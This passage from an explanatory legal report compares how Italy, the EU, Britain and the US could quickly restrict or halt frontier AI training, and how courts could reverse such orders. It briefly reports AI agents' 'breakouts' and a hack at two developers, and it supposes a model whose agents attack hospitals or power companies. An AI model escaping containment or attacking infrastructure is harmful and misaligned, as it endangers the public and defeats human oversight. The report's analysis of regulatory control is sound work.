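Lawyers disagree about whether any of these powers apply to training. The Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, but some people familiar with the Commission's plans think poor risk assessment during internal research could still break the law.

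### Interim measures

The EU has had a faster procedure since August 10, 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The Commission also needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. It can then keep a model off the European market, with no minimum waiting period.

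The same regulation gives officials much better access to evidence. They can demand the model's weights and the same access as the developer's employees. They can also require the developer to turn off logging that would record what the evaluators did. American officials had no comparable powers in June 2026.

The interim power may be open to legal challenge. The Commission adopted the regulation under two articles of the AI Act that require it to write detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that lead to fines. Article 93 of the Act mentions requests for measures, but not interim orders. A developer could argue that the Commission used a procedural regulation to give itself a new power. The Commission could answer that the Act already lets it have a model withdrawn and the regulation only lets it do so earlier. That answer seems fair, but no court has ruled on it.

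Competition law offers some evidence of how fast the Commission might act. In 2019 it ordered interim measures against the chipmaker Broadcom, its first in 18 years, 112 days after formally opening its investigation. It could move faster against a dangerous AI model, but it has little practice at imposing such measures.

### Review by the EU courts

A developer can ask the EU courts to annul any decision the Commission makes under the Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms. The developer has about two months to file, and the decision stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it. To get a suspension, the developer must show that it has a plausible case and will otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. European judges rarely accept lost revenue as irreparable harm, though a company's likely collapse can be enough.

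In July 2001 the Commission issued an interim order requiring IMS Health, which sold data on medicine sales, to share its way of organising the data with competitors. The president of the EU's lower court suspended the order on August 10, 38 days after it was issued, and the Commission eventually withdrew it. That order would have changed the market in a way that was hard to undo, whereas a developer can restart a paused training run or release a model late.

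### Have the EU investigations opened?

In October 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their agents' breakouts. It also wanted to know whether any organisation in the EU had suffered a breach. By December 6 it had not opened a formal investigation of either company. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers were already disputing whether the Act applied.

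A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that proceedings could begin in December or slip to January.

By then, 138 days had passed since OpenAI announced the Hugging Face hack, and the Commission had completed only part of the second of the five steps. Some of the delay was excusable because the Commission couldn't enforce these duties until August 2. OpenAI had also stopped the training in July and introduced new controls, so there was less urgency by October. The Commission was still much slower than the Garante, which took ten days to act on ChatGPT and didn't need a reply from OpenAI first.

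### Emergency regulations in Britain

Britain has no law like the AI Act, but the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers very broad emergency powers. The King normally makes emergency regulations at a meeting of the Privy Council, on ministers' advice. If arranging that would cause serious delay, the prime minister or another senior minister can make them alone. A minister could probably sign a short regulation the same day a danger signal appeared, if the lawyers were ready.

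The regulations are lawful only if an emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen. The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to security. Damage to human welfare can mean deaths, damage to property, or disruption to communications, energy supplies or health services. The regulations must also be urgent and necessary to prevent, control or reduce the harm. The minister must declare in writing that these conditions are met and that the measures are proportionate.

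A frontier model whose agents were attacking hospitals or power companies would fit this definition well. Ministers could also act before anyone was hurt, but they would have to show that an emergency was about to occur, which would be harder to do from a bad test result.

Once the conditions are met, the regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do. The 2004 Act expressly lets them prohibit "specified activities", so ministers wouldn't have to stretch an export or privacy law to cover AI training. The regulations could also let officials enter a data centre or seize equipment. But the penalties for breaking them are weak, with a maximum prison sentence of three months.

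Ministers must present the regulations to Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both houses approve them. Parliament can also amend or cancel them, and it must be recalled if it is on a long break. Even with Parliament's approval, the regulations expire 30 days after ministers make them. Ministers can then make new regulations if the same conditions are met, but Parliament must vote to approve those too.

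Thirty days would be enough to stop some training runs and investigate. For a longer halt, the government would need an ordinary statute, which Britain can pass quickly. On Saturday, April 12, 2025, Parliament returned from its Easter break to stop British Steel's Chinese owner from closing the company's blast furnaces. It passed a law giving ministers power to direct steel companies, and the law took effect the same day.

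British ministers have preferred other laws to the Civil Contingencies Act even in serious emergencies. Boris Johnson announced a national lockdown on March 23, 2020, and the health secretary made the regulations three days later under public health legislation, before Parliament had voted on them. No comparable law covers AI training, so the Civil Contingencies Act might be the government's best option.

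### How British courts could overturn a halt

A developer could ask the High Court to review the regulations from the first day. British judges can't strike down an Act of Parliament, but they can quash emergency regulations, even ones that change an Act. A judge might find that there was no emergency, that the halt was disproportionate, or that it violated the developer's human rights, which include a right to property. The judge could suspend the regulations before a full hearing, though British courts are usually reluctant to suspend legislation.

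UK courts have overruled the government on security matters before. In January 2010, the Supreme Court held that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by freezing terrorism suspects' assets under orders that lacked clear authority from Parliament. The court refused to delay the effect of its ruling, and 14 days after the judgment Parliament passed a temporary law restoring the freezes. If a court struck down an AI halt, a government with a majority in the House of Commons might restore it in the same way, whereas an American president would need both houses of Congress to pass a law.

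### Compared with the American routes

The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic is the closest American match for Italy's orders. In each case, officials restricted a product within days, and the company got out of the restriction mostly through negotiation. Italy had the stronger legal basis, because the GDPR expressly allows a ban on processing personal data, while the American letter relied on a disputed reading of export law.

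Britain's emergency power resembles the one in the FRONTIER Act, but a British order would be easier to reverse. The developer could go to court immediately instead of waiting up to 45 days, and Parliament could vote against the government within about a week.

| Route | Time to a restriction | Automatic end | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT | 10 days after the leak | Within 30 days unless the board ratified it | Garante or an Italian court |
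| Italy, DeepSeek | 2 days after the first questions | None | Garante or an Italian court |
| EU, ordinary steps | None after 138 days | None | Commission or EU courts |
| EU, interim measures | Apparently never used | None in the regulation | Commission or EU courts |
| UK, emergency regulations | Apparently never used; possibly the same day | 7 days without Parliament's approval, otherwise 30 | Ministers, Parliament or the High Court |
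| US, letter to Anthropic | About 1 day after the warning | None | Commerce Department, or a court on narrow grounds |

Italy, the EU and the UK would also have trouble halting frontier training, because most of it takes place in the United States. A British regulation could stop work in British data centres, and perhaps work by staff in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, but an American company could continue the training run in the United States. The EU could threaten to keep the finished model off its market, and a developer with many European customers might pause training to avoid that. A company that expected to earn more by finishing before its competitors could keep training and release the model elsewhere.
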